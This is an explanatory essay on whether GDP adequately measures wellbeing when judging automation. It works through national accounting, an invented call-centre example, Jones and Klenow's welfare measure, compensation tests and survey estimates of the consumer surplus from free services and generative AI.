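# Is GDP an Adequate Measure of Wellbeing for Judging Automation?

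## What GDP counts, and what the net benefit of automation means

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Governments use it to identify recessions, international bodies use it to sort countries into groups, and newspapers treat its growth rate as a sign of progress. Automation is the use of machines or software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to do tasks that people did before. It usually raises output and therefore GDP, and people who favour automation often cite that rise as proof that society has gained.

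People disagree about whether the proof works. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concedes that GDP leaves out a good deal but still calls it "a pretty darn good baseline" for judging living standards. In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, appointed by the UN Secretary-General, warned that AI could bring much faster productivity growth and mass unemployment at the same time, and that judging AI only by its contribution to GDP "would be myopic". The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what GDP measures.

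### What goes into the total

GDP counts only final goods, because their prices already include the cost of the materials used to make them. When a baker buys flour to make bread, statisticians treat the flour as an intermediate good and count only the loaf. They can calculate GDP by adding up what buyers spend on final goods, the value that each producer adds to the materials it buys, or the incomes, mainly wages and profits, that production generates. Whatever a buyer spends becomes somebody's income, so the three totals agree apart from measurement errors.

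What counts as production is a matter of convention. The Bureau of Economic Analysis explains the convention for the American figures in *Production boundary*. The Bureau counts most goods and services that firms make for the market, most of what governments and nonprofits provide, and the housing that homeowners in effect provide to themselves. It excludes unpaid household work, volunteer work and the natural growth of forests.

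### From quantities to a growth rate

Nominal GDP values a country's output at current prices, so it rises when the country produces more and also when prices rise. Real GDP corrects for price changes, and its growth rate is the one reported in headlines. That rate is the average percentage growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by the good's share of total spending in the first year.

Macmillan's *Calculating Real GDP*, a textbook extract, imagines an economy that produces only apples and oranges:

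| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity, year 1 (billions) | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Price, year 1 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Spending, year 1 (billions) | $500 | $500 |
| Share of spending, year 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Quantity, year 2 (billions) | 2,200 | 1,200 |
| Price, year 2 | $0.30 | $0.70 |
| Growth in quantity | 10% | 20% |
| Share × growth | 5 points | 10 points |

Total spending rose 50%, from $1,000 billion to $1,500 billion, but mostly because fruit prices rose. Real GDP rose by 5 + 10 = 15%. Valuing the second year's fruit at the first year's prices gives the same 15% increase, from $1,000 billion to $1,150 billion.

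Using the second year's prices instead gives growth of 15.4%, because oranges, the faster-growing fruit, have become relatively more expensive and so count for more. As Moulton (2003) explained in *Working with Chain-type Aggregates*, the Bureau used the prices of one fixed base year until 1996. It now calculates a Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two answers (here 15.2%), for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the yearly results together in a chain. The textbook *Essentials of Economics in Context* (2024) gives an example in which nominal GDP rises from $200 to $300 and the Fisher index is 1.225, so real GDP is $245. If the next year's index were 1.152, real GDP would be $200 × 1.225 × 1.152, or about $282.

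Because GDP growth is a weighted sum, statisticians can split it by source. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, American real GDP grew by 3.6% in the last quarter of 2003, and consumer spending accounted for 2.2 points of that. If consumer spending had stayed flat, GDP would have grown by 1.4%.

Real GDP growth weights each good by how much people spend on it, regardless of how much it benefits them. If software doubles the output of an industry that accounts for 1% of spending, real GDP rises by about 1%. If the product then becomes very cheap, the industry's share of spending may shrink, and its later growth will add less to real GDP growth. This is one reason some economists doubt that growth rates can be used to compare distant futures.

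### What the definition leaves out

GDP deliberately leaves out unpaid housework and leisure. A parent who cooks dinner adds only the price of the ingredients to GDP, while a restaurant that cooks the same dinner adds the price of the meal. If a country used its new machines to move to a four-day week and produced exactly as much as before, real GDP would not change, because free time is not bought or sold.

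Free services have no price, so the national accounts record nothing when someone uses a search engine. Advertisers' payments for the search engine count in GDP only as part of the prices of the products they advertise. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP expects the 2025 revision of the international accounting rules to take years to put into practice, and much of the value of free services to stay outside headline GDP even then. The problem is milder for paid goods, where the accounts leave out consumer surplus, which is the most a buyer would pay minus the price. Someone who would pay $600 a year for broadband but pays $400 has a surplus of $200, and only the $400 enters the accounts.

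Pollution is the usual example of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. The accounts include a power station's electricity sales but not its smoke, which nobody buys.

GDP is also a total, so it doesn't show who receives the income. Other figures do, such as the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. The labour share can fall while GDP rises. Johnston (2024), a retired UN statistician, points out in the policy brief *Beyond GDP* that the accounts behind GDP already contain household disposable income, which the 2025 rules adjust for services that governments provide free, such as schooling and health care. Johnston would like people to quote this figure alongside GDP.

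Simon Kuznets, who built the first official American national income figures, would not have disagreed with any of this. In 1932, during the Depression, the Senate asked the Department of Commerce to estimate national income. Senator Robert La Follette wanted more federal spending, and *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020) recounts that deciding where to spend required better data than the government had. The department put Kuznets, of the National Bureau of Economic Research, in charge, and its report, *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), reached the Senate that January. His summary, *National Income, 1929-1932* (Kuznets, 1934), published in June, estimated that income produced fell 53% between 1929 and 1932, before any correction for falling prices.

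Kuznets nevertheless warned the Senate that a country's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from its national income, as Johnston quotes. *GDP*, a Policy Research in Macroeconomics essay on the 1934 report, quotes his example that a 30% decline in national income could mean a 30% decline in welfare only with "a host of 'ifs'". Two of his reasons bear directly on automation. Welfare depends on who gets the income, and national income doesn't measure how hard or unpleasant the work was.

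Kuznets also knew that what to count was a choice. His 1934 estimates exclude housework because it was part of family life rather than business life. They also exclude the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which he put at about $2.7 billion for 1930 and which the Bureau now includes. Jorgenson (2017), in *Production and Welfare*, argues that people later confused GDP with welfare because the national accounts had no measure of welfare, so they used GDP instead.

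### The no-automation path

Suppose a country's real GDP is $1,000 billion when its firms install new software and $1,030 billion a year later. Because the population grew and other inventions arrived, GDP might have reached $1,020 billion without the software. The no-automation path is this estimate of how the economy would have grown without the automation. The software's contribution is the difference between actual GDP and that path, which is $10 billion rather than the full $30 billion.

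A comparison with the year before can mislead in either direction. If GDP falls from $1,000 billion to $980 billion in a recession, but would have fallen to $970 billion without the software, then the software added $10 billion even though GDP fell. Similarly, a clerk whose pay rises from $40,000 to $40,400 after the machines arrive may feel no loss, but if pay would otherwise have reached $41,000, automation has cost the clerk $600 a year.

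Written out, the net benefit is a sum over years:

net benefit = sum of (wellbeing with automation − wellbeing on the no-automation path)

Judging automation by GDP means using real GDP as a proxy for wellbeing. That judgment can be wrong because the estimated path of real GDP is inaccurate or because real GDP is a poor proxy for wellbeing, and a more accurate estimate would not fix the second problem.

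Nobody can observe what would have happened without automation, so researchers usually estimate it by comparing firms, regions or occupations that automated with similar ones that did not. This works poorly when the two groups affect each other. For example, if an automating firm grows by taking customers from a rival that did not automate, the gap between the two firms is wider than the gain to the country.

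### One call centre in the accounts

Marlow Broadband is an invented company with 100,000 household customers who each pay $400 a year, so its annual sales are $40 million. It buys $10 million of goods and services from other firms, so it adds $30 million of value. Of that, $18 million goes to staff, a labour share of 60%, and $12 million goes to the owners. The staff include 100 call-centre agents who are paid $40,000 each, or $4 million in total.

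Marlow replaces all 100 agents with software that runs on servers it already owns. It pays a software company $0.8 million a year and spends $0.2 million more on electricity, so it saves $3 million. It gives $1 million of the saving to customers by cutting the price to $390, and keeps $2 million as profit. Seventy of the agents find work with a home-care company at $30,000, and 30 are still looking a year later.

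Three assumptions simplify the arithmetic. Without automation, the agents would have kept their jobs and the price would have stayed at $400. The software and power companies meet Marlow's order from idle capacity. The home-care company sells the new hours of care for exactly what it pays the carers.

| What changes | Amount a year | Does it reach GDP? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of the 100 agents | −$4.0m | Yes |
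| Wages of the 70 who become carers | +$2.1m | Yes, matching new sales of home care |
| Marlow's profit | +$2.0m | Yes |
| Income of the software and power companies | +$1.0m | Yes |
| Lower price for customers | +$1.0m | In real GDP only, through the price correction |
| Change in real GDP | +$2.1m | |
| Damage from the extra smoke, say | −$0.05m | No |
| Customers' extra time trying to reach a person, say | 10,000 hours | No |
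| Worry, free time and unpaid work of the 30 without jobs | No price | No |
| Which people gained and which lost | | No, only the sum |

Nominal GDP rises by $1.1 million, since households spend $1 million less on broadband and $2.1 million more on care. Real GDP rises by $2.1 million because the country has as many broadband connections as before, plus the care.

All of the gain in real GDP comes from the 70 carers. If none of the agents had found work, real GDP would not have risen. Marlow's total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would still have gone up, but the $4 million would only have moved from the agents to owners, customers and suppliers. If all 100 had found jobs at their old pay, real GDP would have risen by $4 million. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on what happens to people after they leave the company, which a company's report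 of its cost savings does not cover.

If the software company is foreign, its $0.8 million is an import, which statisticians subtract, so the gain falls to $1.3 million. If Marlow buys the system outright, the purchase counts as investment and raises GDP that year. Statisticians deduct the system's wear from net domestic product but not from GDP.

The carers have lost $10,000 each and the 30 without work $40,000 each, so the agents are $1.9 million worse off in total. Everyone else has gained $4 million. When these gains and losses are summed, a dollar lost by a carer cancels a dollar gained by a shareholder. Marlow's labour share has dropped from 60% to 50%, since staff now receive $14 million of its $28 million of value added. GDP excludes any unemployment benefit that the 30 receive, because it is a transfer. It also excludes the care if one of them spends the year looking after a sick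 parent.

The table is only as accurate as its assumption about what would have happened without the software. Suppose Marlow had been about to move the call centre abroad. The agents would then have lost their jobs anyway, so none of their lost wages would count as a cost of automation.

### Five views

Some economists and commentators think GDP is a good enough guide, because people in countries with higher real GDP per person tend to live longer, get more schooling and be more satisfied. Others think it misses much of the benefit, above all from free services and new kinds of goods. A third group objects that GDP counts harm and cost as gain, since spending to repair damage or replace worn-out equipment raises the total like any other spending. Some critics make the more technical argument that GDP growth cannot rank possible futures, because it weights goods by their shares of spending,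 and those shares change along the way. Still others, including the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which proposes 31 indicators, would judge progress by a set of measures with GDP as one input among several.

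## The case that GDP is a good enough guide

Few defenders of GDP claim that it measures wellbeing. In *Hooray for GDP!*, Oulton (2012) urged a commission at the London School of Economics (LSE) to recommend policies for faster growth, while accepting that GDP measures output. He argued that output is part of welfare, because people want goods and services, and also an indicator of it, because countries that produce more per person tend to do better on things that nobody buys or sells.

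Some economists doubt that extra goods make people in rich countries happier. In American surveys, richer people say they are happier than poorer people do, but average happiness did not rise as the country grew richer. This is the Easterlin paradox, which other economists dispute. The usual explanation is that people care about their position relative to others. Oulton answers with a thought experiment. British GDP per head has risen about twelvefold since 1800. He imagines that productivity had grown just as fast but nobody had invented a new consumer product, so people could spend their higher incomes only on things like food, candles, woollen clothes and horse-drawn carriages. He guesses that they would work far fewer hours than people do now. If he is right, people today keep working because they want refrigerators and air travel, not only because they want to outrank someone. But people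 trying to keep up with their neighbours would also work long hours.

### Health, survival and schooling

Income is strongly linked to basic living conditions. Using 2005 data for up to 146 countries, Oulton found that household consumption per head had a correlation of 0.71 with life expectancy and −0.65 with infant mortality. The Cato essay *GDP Is Good, Actually* (Lincicome, 2026) adds evidence from within countries. European regions with higher real GDP per head had longer life expectancy between 2008 and 2019, and American metropolitan areas with higher GDP per head had more jobs and fewer single-parent households.

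Pritchett and Lewis (2022), in *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough*, revised in 2026, asked whether any reasonable index of basic living conditions could fail to track GDP per head. They scored countries on 22 measures of health, schooling, living conditions and the environment, from 1 for the worst country to 100 for the best. For the "basics", they picked the measures that moved most closely with one another, since choosing them by their link to GDP would have made the argument circular. Fourteen qualified, including nutrition, shelter, life expectancy and secondary schooling. Across 167 countries, GDP per head explained 81% of the variation in the resulting index. No country at or below $2,030 per head scored above 42, and no country at or above $27,010, roughly Malaysia's level, scored below 74. They name one exception to the general pattern, Equatorial Guinea,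 where a kleptocratic government kept the oil money for a few.

They then tested how well their result held up by building 100,000 indices, each from one randomly chosen indicator in each of seven areas such as health, housing and water. With equal weights, GDP per head explained at least 62.5% of the variation in every index. When the weights were also random, the lowest figure was 33%, but that index put about three-quarters of its weight on child wasting and exposure to fine particles in the air, a weighting nobody would choose.

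The link weakens as countries get richer. At $6,450 per head, 1% more GDP goes with a 0.46% higher score, compared with 0.20% at $27,010. Pritchett and Lewis also estimated the effect of growth within single countries, on the admittedly strong assumption that households follow the same curve as countries. In Denmark, 1% growth shared evenly would raise the index by 0.10%, and growth that favoured the rich would barely raise it. Emissions worsen steadily as GDP per head rises, and none of the environmental measures qualified as a basic.

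Lant Pritchett's *Economic Growth in Five Figures (one with five variants)* defends growth mainly as a priority for poor countries, and does not object to New Zealand's government rejecting growth as its objective. If automation raises output mostly in countries that are already rich, then the best evidence for GDP comes from poorer countries than the ones where output would grow.

### Paying for public services

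Output also pays for things that GDP measures badly or not at all. Lincicome argues that richer societies can afford better hospitals, cleaner water, and more schooling and leisure. Pritchett makes a similar point about poor countries, where governments collect a smaller share of a smaller GDP in tax and must fund schools, roads, courts and anti-poverty programmes from that limited revenue. Redistribution can't make up for low output. Pritchett and Lewis estimate that even a Pakistani at the 90th percentile of consumption has worse basic living conditions than a poor Dane.

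With automation, however, the government has to be able to tax whoever receives the new income. Many countries tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose the tax rates in the Marlow Broadband example are 30% on wages and 20% on profits. Before the software arrives, the 100 agents pay $1.2 million in tax. Afterwards, the 70 carers pay $0.63 million, Marlow pays $0.4 million on its extra profit, and its suppliers pay $0.2 million if all their extra income is profit. The new total is $1.23 million. Real GDP has risen by $2.1 million, but tax revenue has risen by only $30,000. A benefit of $1,000 for each of the 30 unemployed agents would use up that extra revenue.

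### Practical advantages

American statisticians usually publish a first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends, and they follow rules that resemble those of nearly every other country. Oulton (2018), in *GDP and the System of National Accounts*, points out that everyday statements, such as the claim that China became the world's largest economy in 2014, rely on these shared rules. The rules also make GDP harder to falsify, because an official who inflates the spending total has to adjust the production and income totals to match.

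Governments can still manipulate GDP figures, and Lincicome concedes that authoritarian ones have a strong incentive to do so. He also grants that GDP can mislead in petrostates and tax havens, and that surges and collapses in imports around the 2025 US tariffs distorted the quarterly figures. Honest statisticians also have to make ad hoc adjustments. Oulton complained in 2012 that Britain's statistics office adjusted the growth of some industries, such as banking, to make its output and spending totals match.

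Still, measures that cover more of life tend to have bigger gaps in their data. The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow had this problem when they built one of the best-known alternatives, and their results are the strongest single piece of evidence for using GDP.

### Jones and Klenow's welfare measure

In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2016) imagine a person who will live a whole life as a random member of some country's population, and so might be rich or poor, or die young. They ask what fraction of American consumption would make this person indifferent between life in the United States and life in the other country, and call this fraction λ (lambda). A λ of 0.9 for France means that life in France is as good as life in the United States with 10% less consumption.

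To calculate it they need a formula for how good a life is:

U = expected sum over ages a of βᵃ × S(a) × u(C, ℓ)

u(C, ℓ) = ū + log C + v(ℓ)

S(a) is the chance of surviving to age a, and β, set at 0.99, slightly discounts later years. C is consumption in a year, and ℓ is the share of waking time not spent on paid work. The logarithm means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so an extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The constant ū stands for the value of being alive. Jones and Klenow set it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million, in line with studies of what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. λ solves U_US(λ) = U_i(1), where U_US(λ) is expected lifetime wellbeing in the United States with all consumption multiplied by λ, and U_i(1) is the same measure for country i with consumption unchanged.

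With some simplifying assumptions the answer splits into four parts:

log λ = (e − e_US)/e_US × (ū + log c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2)  [survival]
 + log c − log c_US  [consumption]
 + v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US)  [leisure]
 − (σ² − σ²_US)/2  [inequality]

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption and σ is the standard deviation of log consumption, which is larger in more unequal countries. The survival part multiplies the percentage difference in life expectancy by the value of a year of life. The table for France in 2007 splits the consumption part into two rows, because people consume only part of GDP.

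| | United States | France | Adds to log λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (US = 100) | 100 | 70.3 | −0.352 |
| Consumption as a share of GDP | 84.5% | 77.6% | −0.085 |
| Life expectancy (years) | 77.8 | 80.8 | +0.176 |
| Hours worked per person | 836 | 613 | +0.067 |
| Inequality (σ) | 0.658 | 0.471 | +0.106 |
| Total | | | −0.088 |

French GDP per person was 30% below the American figure, but French welfare was less than 9% below the American level (a log λ of −0.088, or a λ of about 0.915).

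Jones and Klenow did this in two ways. For 13 countries, from Malawi to the United States, they used household surveys of consumption and working hours, and divided each household's consumption equally among its members. The samples ranged from about 10,000 people in Russia to 1.1 million in Indonesia. For 152 countries they used the simpler formula and public data. They had data on working hours for only 52 of these countries, and assumed American values where figures were missing.

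The correlation between λ and GDP per person, both in logs, was 0.98 among the 13 countries and 0.96 among the 152. These correlations strongly support using GDP as a guide, but the median gap between welfare and income in the 13 countries was still about 35%. Incomes in the sample differ by a factor of more than 64, so a 35% gap barely lowers the correlation. Such a gap matters a lot when comparing countries with similar incomes, as these figures for 2007 show.

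| Country (US = 100) | GDP per person | Welfare (λ) | Main reasons for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 70.3 | 91.5 | Longer lives, less inequality |
| Norway | 112.8 | 81.0 | Saves much of its oil income |
| Singapore | 117.1 | 56.7 | Consumes 43% of GDP, works long hours |
| South Korea | 58.3 | 45.2 | Low consumption, long hours |
| Botswana | 25.1 | 4.3 | Life expectancy of 52, low consumption, high inequality |

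By GDP, Singapore is 67% ahead of France. By λ, it is 38% behind.

The record for growth is similar. In seven countries between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare grew by an average of 3.1% a year and income by 2.1%, with most of the gap due to people living longer. Much of that gap is presumably irrelevant to judging automation, because lives would have lengthened without it too. But longer hours and rising inequality of consumption and leisure took about 0.42 points a year off US welfare growth between 1984 and 2006, and automation could plausibly affect all of them.

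The 35% gap ranges from 30% to 45% under the other assumptions Jones and Klenow tried. Their measure excludes illness, crime, political freedom and the natural environment, and it applies one set of preferences to everyone. Some results are sensitive to choices that seem technical. For example, American welfare is 106 times Malawi's if a lost year of life is valued at Malawian living standards, and 796 times if valued at American ones.

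The formula also has an awkward implication for automation, because it includes work only as something that lowers wellbeing. With Jones and Klenow's numbers, going from 1,800 hours of work a year to none raises a person's wellbeing by 0.67 on the log scale, and halving their consumption lowers it by 0.69. Under the formula, someone who loses a full-time job and half their consumption is therefore almost exactly as well off as before, which is hard to believe of anyone who wanted to keep the job.

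### Could the winners repay the losers?

The usual defence of adding up gains and losses that fall on different people goes back to 1939, when the economist Nicholas Kaldor discussed Britain's 1846 repeal of its tariffs on grain. Landlords lost and people who bought bread gained. Kaldor argued that economists could still call repeal an improvement, because the gainers could have repaid the landlords in full and still been better off. Whether the government made them do so was, in his view, a political question. The economist John Hicks took up the argument the same year, and later added a version in which a change counts as an improvement if the losers could not afford to pay the gainers to call it off.

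In the call-centre example, the agents lose $1.9 million a year and everyone else gains $4 million. If the gainers compensated the agents in full, they would have $2.1 million left, which equals the rise in real GDP. If none of the agents had found work, the gainers would have nothing left, and real GDP would not have risen. In this example, GDP is literally "a measure of possibilities", as the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, calls it.

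This holds only because the example counts no loss except the agents' pay. Agents who also miss the status, company or routine of their old jobs would need compensation for that too. The $2.1 million left over would give each of the 100 agents $21,000 a year. If they would need more than that on average, the change fails Kaldor's test even though real GDP rises. Tibor Scitovsky found a different problem in 1941. Because a change alters prices and incomes, both the change and its reversal can pass the test.

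### Whether anyone repaid them

Hicks hoped that if a country kept making changes that passed the test, nearly everyone would be better off in the long run without explicit repayment. Oulton's American figures give this some support. He used a measure from the Levy Economics Institute that covers household income after taxes and benefits, plus public services such as health and education and the value of housework. For the median household it grew by 0.67% a year between 1959 and 2007, while GDP per head grew by 2.18%. Oulton broke down the gap between the two rates as follows.

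| | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Growth for the median household | 0.67 |
| Households became smaller | +0.34 |
| Inequality widened | +0.30 |
| The two series use different price indices | +0.45 |
| Remainder, probably fast-growing investment and slow-growing housework | +0.42 |
| Growth of GDP per head | 2.18 |

Inequality accounts for only a fifth of the gap, and Oulton concludes that the median household gained significantly from growth. It did, but the measure for that household rose by about 38% over the 48 years, while GDP per head almost tripled. Oulton prefers to treat growth and distribution as separate questions, partly because people think some unequal rewards, such as Nobel prizes, are deserved. He does not argue that GDP is a better guide to welfare than the median measure.

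A median can rise while some people lose badly. The United States once had a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962. It paid for retraining and for income support beyond ordinary unemployment benefit. Certain workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could instead receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. On those terms, a Marlow agent over 50 who became a carer and lost $10,000 a year in pay would get back $5,000 a year, for only two years.

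Government transfers fell well short of the wages lost to Chinese import competition. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared American local labour markets with different levels of exposure to that competition. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, annual household wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while government transfers rose by about $58 per person. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for less than a dollar of the $58, and most of the rest came through general programmes such as medical and disability benefits.

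Evidence on retraining under Trade Adjustment Assistance conflicts. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica for the Department of Labor found that, four years after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 a year less than similar unemployed workers. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used the fact that some government investigators approved applications more readily than others. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the advantage faded by the end. Hyman's comparison is probably more reliable, because workers who choose retraining may differ from those who do not. Even so, the programme reached few people and never covered those who lost their jobs to machines, and the Department of Labor stopped certifying new groups of workers in July 2022.

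Kaldor's argument shows that automation could benefit everyone, but the American record gives little reason to expect this without new policy. The size of the transfers needed depends mainly on how much of the new income goes to the owners of capital.

### What the view assumes about automation

Pritchett and Lewis explain why GDP per head works so well across countries. Average incomes differ enormously between countries, while inequality within a country tends to be stable, so growth usually reaches ordinary households. Applying this to automation assumes that automation leaves the distribution of income roughly unchanged, which is disputed. Pritchett's result on poverty has the same limitation. Across 189 national surveys, the consumption of the median household explains 98.8% of the variation in poverty rates, but median consumption is not GDP per head. If automation raises GDP per head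 but not median consumption, the result gives no reason to expect less poverty.

The argument also depends on growth from automation resembling the growth that made rich countries rich. Countries with high GDP per head usually also have good schools, courts and hospitals, but a machine that replaces call-centre agents provides none of these. The economist Philip Trammell objects more generally that correlations across countries do not carry over to possible futures.

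Lincicome thinks policies that improve growth "deserve preferential treatment", but accepts that some policies would raise GDP and still be wrong. He also thinks GDP is more likely to understate progress than overstate it. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) takes that possibility seriously too.

A presumption in favour of growth makes more sense in some countries than in others. Pritchett and Lewis estimate that 10% growth that favoured the rich would raise the index of basics by about 4.5% in Ethiopia and by almost nothing in Denmark.

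## The case that GDP misses much of the benefit

Lincicome suspects that GDP tends to understate progress. If so, automation is a likely source of the error, because software can often do for free what people used to pay for. In *GDP-B*, a talk to economic statisticians, Brynjolfsson (2025) distinguished three cases. When people buy more haircuts, GDP and consumer surplus both rise. When they use a free map on their phones more, their surplus rises and GDP stays the same. When they stop buying encyclopedias because Wikipedia is free, their surplus rises and GDP falls.

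Photography is an example. People took about 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the price of a photo fell from about 50 cents to nothing. Sales of digital cameras fell from 121 million in 2010 to 8 million in 2023. Suppose someone used to buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone, and now buys a $300 phone that takes equally good pictures. Spending falls by $200, while consumer surplus rises by $200. This example slightly exaggerates the problem, because the buyer will probably spend the $200 on something else, and statisticians can treat the better phone as a price cut, as American ones have done since January 2018. But GDP still leaves out the value of the extra photos. Much the same happens when a household replaces a paid tutor with a free chatbot.

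American statistics show little benefit from AI so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), judged AI's effect on productivity growth to be small and attributed the recent pickup mostly to older causes. Consumers may still be gaining a good deal.

### Putting a price on something free

*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a companion to GDP that includes the benefits of new and free goods. (The B stands for benefits.) It builds on an idea John Hicks published in 1940, that a new good's arrival amounts to a price cut. The cut is from the good's reservation price, the lowest price at which buyers would want none of it, to its actual price. People buy none of a good before it exists, just as they would if it were on sale at its reservation price. Statistical offices usually compare only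 goods on sale in both years, so they miss that first cut.

The extra welfare from a new good is approximately:

gain = W × z + ½ × (R − W) × z

W is the good's current price, z is the quantity people use, and R is the earlier reservation price, adjusted for inflation. The first part is the value of the good at its current price, and the second is consumer surplus. The factor of one half comes from assuming that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, so the average buyer's surplus is half that of the buyer willing to pay the most.

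A free good has no price, so economists who want to value it need another measure. They use willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up the whole service. They ask about the whole service because someone who can search the web as often as they like gains almost nothing from one more search, but would still be worse off without the search engine. This amount should already reflect the hidden drawbacks of a free service, because a user who hates the adverts will ask for less.

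The method depends on people answering honestly. In a draft of the same article, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) described offering 2,885 American Facebook users in 2016 and 2017 a single choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a random sum from $1 to $1,000. The researchers promised to carry out the choice of one participant in every 200, and monitored whether those people stayed off the site. Participants had no reason to exaggerate, because their choice might be carried out and they could not haggle. The median user wanted $42.17 for the month, or $506 a year.

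The simpler of their two calculations treats that $506 as extra income. American GDP was $11.51 trillion in 2003, before Facebook, and $19.39 trillion in 2017. Across Facebook's 202 million American users, the extra income adds $102 billion to the 2017 figure. After correction for inflation, this raises growth over the period from 28.82% to 29.50%, or by 0.05 percentage points a year.

The other calculation uses the welfare formula, and so needs a reservation price for Facebook in 2003, which nobody could observe. The researchers drew a line through the participants' choices and read off the payment at which nobody would keep the service. That came to $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars, or about $2,792 in 2017 dollars. They then counted only the consumer surplus part of the formula:

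½ × ($2,792 − $506) × 202 million = $231 billion

This is 1.54% of 2003 GDP in 2017 prices, or 0.11 percentage points a year over 14 years. The result depends heavily on the choice of reservation price.

| Method | Reservation price (2003 dollars a year) | Growth a year, 2003–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Official real GDP | None | 1.83% |
| Extra income | None needed | 1.87% |
| Twice the median answer | $780 | 1.84% |
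| Line without the $1 and $1,000 offers | $2,152 | 1.91% |
| Line through all twelve offers | $8,126 | 2.20% |

Including two more price points would have raised the estimated gain from $231 billion to $1,013 billion. More than a fifth of users would not give up Facebook for $1,000 a month, and nobody knows how much they would have accepted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GDP misses some of the benefit, but only weak evidence of how much it misses.

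To value smartphone cameras, the same team ran a lottery in a Dutch university laboratory. Each participant named the smallest payment they would accept to give up their phone's camera for a month, and the researchers then drew a price at random. If the price was higher than the participant's figure, the participant received that price and gave up the camera. Participants did best by answering truthfully, because too high a figure risked missing a good offer and too low a figure risked having to accept a bad one. The team estimates that better smartphones added about 0.63 points a year to welfare growth, far more than Facebook did, although the laboratory sample did not represent the Dutch population or the American one.

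### What generative AI is worth to its users

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to tools like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They surveyed Americans who had used generative AI, with final samples of 1,491 in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Each person said whether they would give up all such tools for one month for a sum picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Unlike the Facebook users, they did not risk losing access.

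The researchers fitted a curve to the answers:

share accepting an offer of p dollars = Λ(α + β ln p)

Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and the data determine α and β. The median offer, which half of users accept, is exp(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals between $0 and $500. A user whose minimum is $80 refuses every lower offer and so adds $80 to that area.

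To get a national total, they multiplied the mean by the number of users and by 12 months. The share of adults using generative AI comes from separate surveys by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adults aged 18 to 64 | 205.80 million | 206.29 million |
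| Share using generative AI | 48% | 56% |
| Users | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

For March 2026, 115.33 million users × $124.50 a month × 12 months = $172.3 billion, leaving out users over 64. The total rose by $56 billion, or 48%, in eight months. About $31 billion of the rise came from the higher value per user, $19 billion from the extra users, and $5 billion from the extra users also having the higher value.

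The team ran another survey of 2,000 people in July 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion, 58% above July 2025. Growth had slowed a lot, to 6% in the four months since March. The value per user fell slightly over those months, so all of that growth came from new users, and there must have been at least about 7 million of them.

The estimated surplus is much larger than the companies' revenue. Worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI was around $14.2 billion in 2025, less than a tenth of the American surplus alone. An earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024, against about $7 billion of American revenue. If these surplus estimates are even roughly right, consumers have so far received much more of the benefit than the sellers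 have.

### Who gets the surplus

The mean of $124.50 is eleven times the median of $11.40 because a minority of users value these tools very highly. About 12% refused even $500. The calculation caps each person's value at $500, so this group accounts for about $60 of the $124.50, or about half of the measured surplus. If all of them would also have refused $1,000, raising the cap to $1,000 would have given a total of at least $255 billion.

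Multiplying the median of $11.40 a month by the number of users and by 12 gives about $16 billion a year, compared with $172 billion using the mean. The Facebook calculation used the median to keep extreme answers from dominating, so the two headline results are not directly comparable. The mean is the right basis for a national total, while the median is a better guide to the ordinary user.

In October 2026, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that AI does nothing for most Americans, and Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replied that Krugman had largely ignored the benefits to consumers, among others. The survey gives both some support, because the total benefit is large but most people get little or none of it. Among adults under 65, 56% use generative AI, and half of those users value it at more than $11.40 a month, so only about 28% of adults under 65 get more than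 that.

The gains also go to different people from the losses. Suppose one of the Marlow agents who took a $10,000 pay cut to become a carer is also a median user of AI. The agent's surplus from AI would be about $137 a year. Even the mean surplus is only $1,494.

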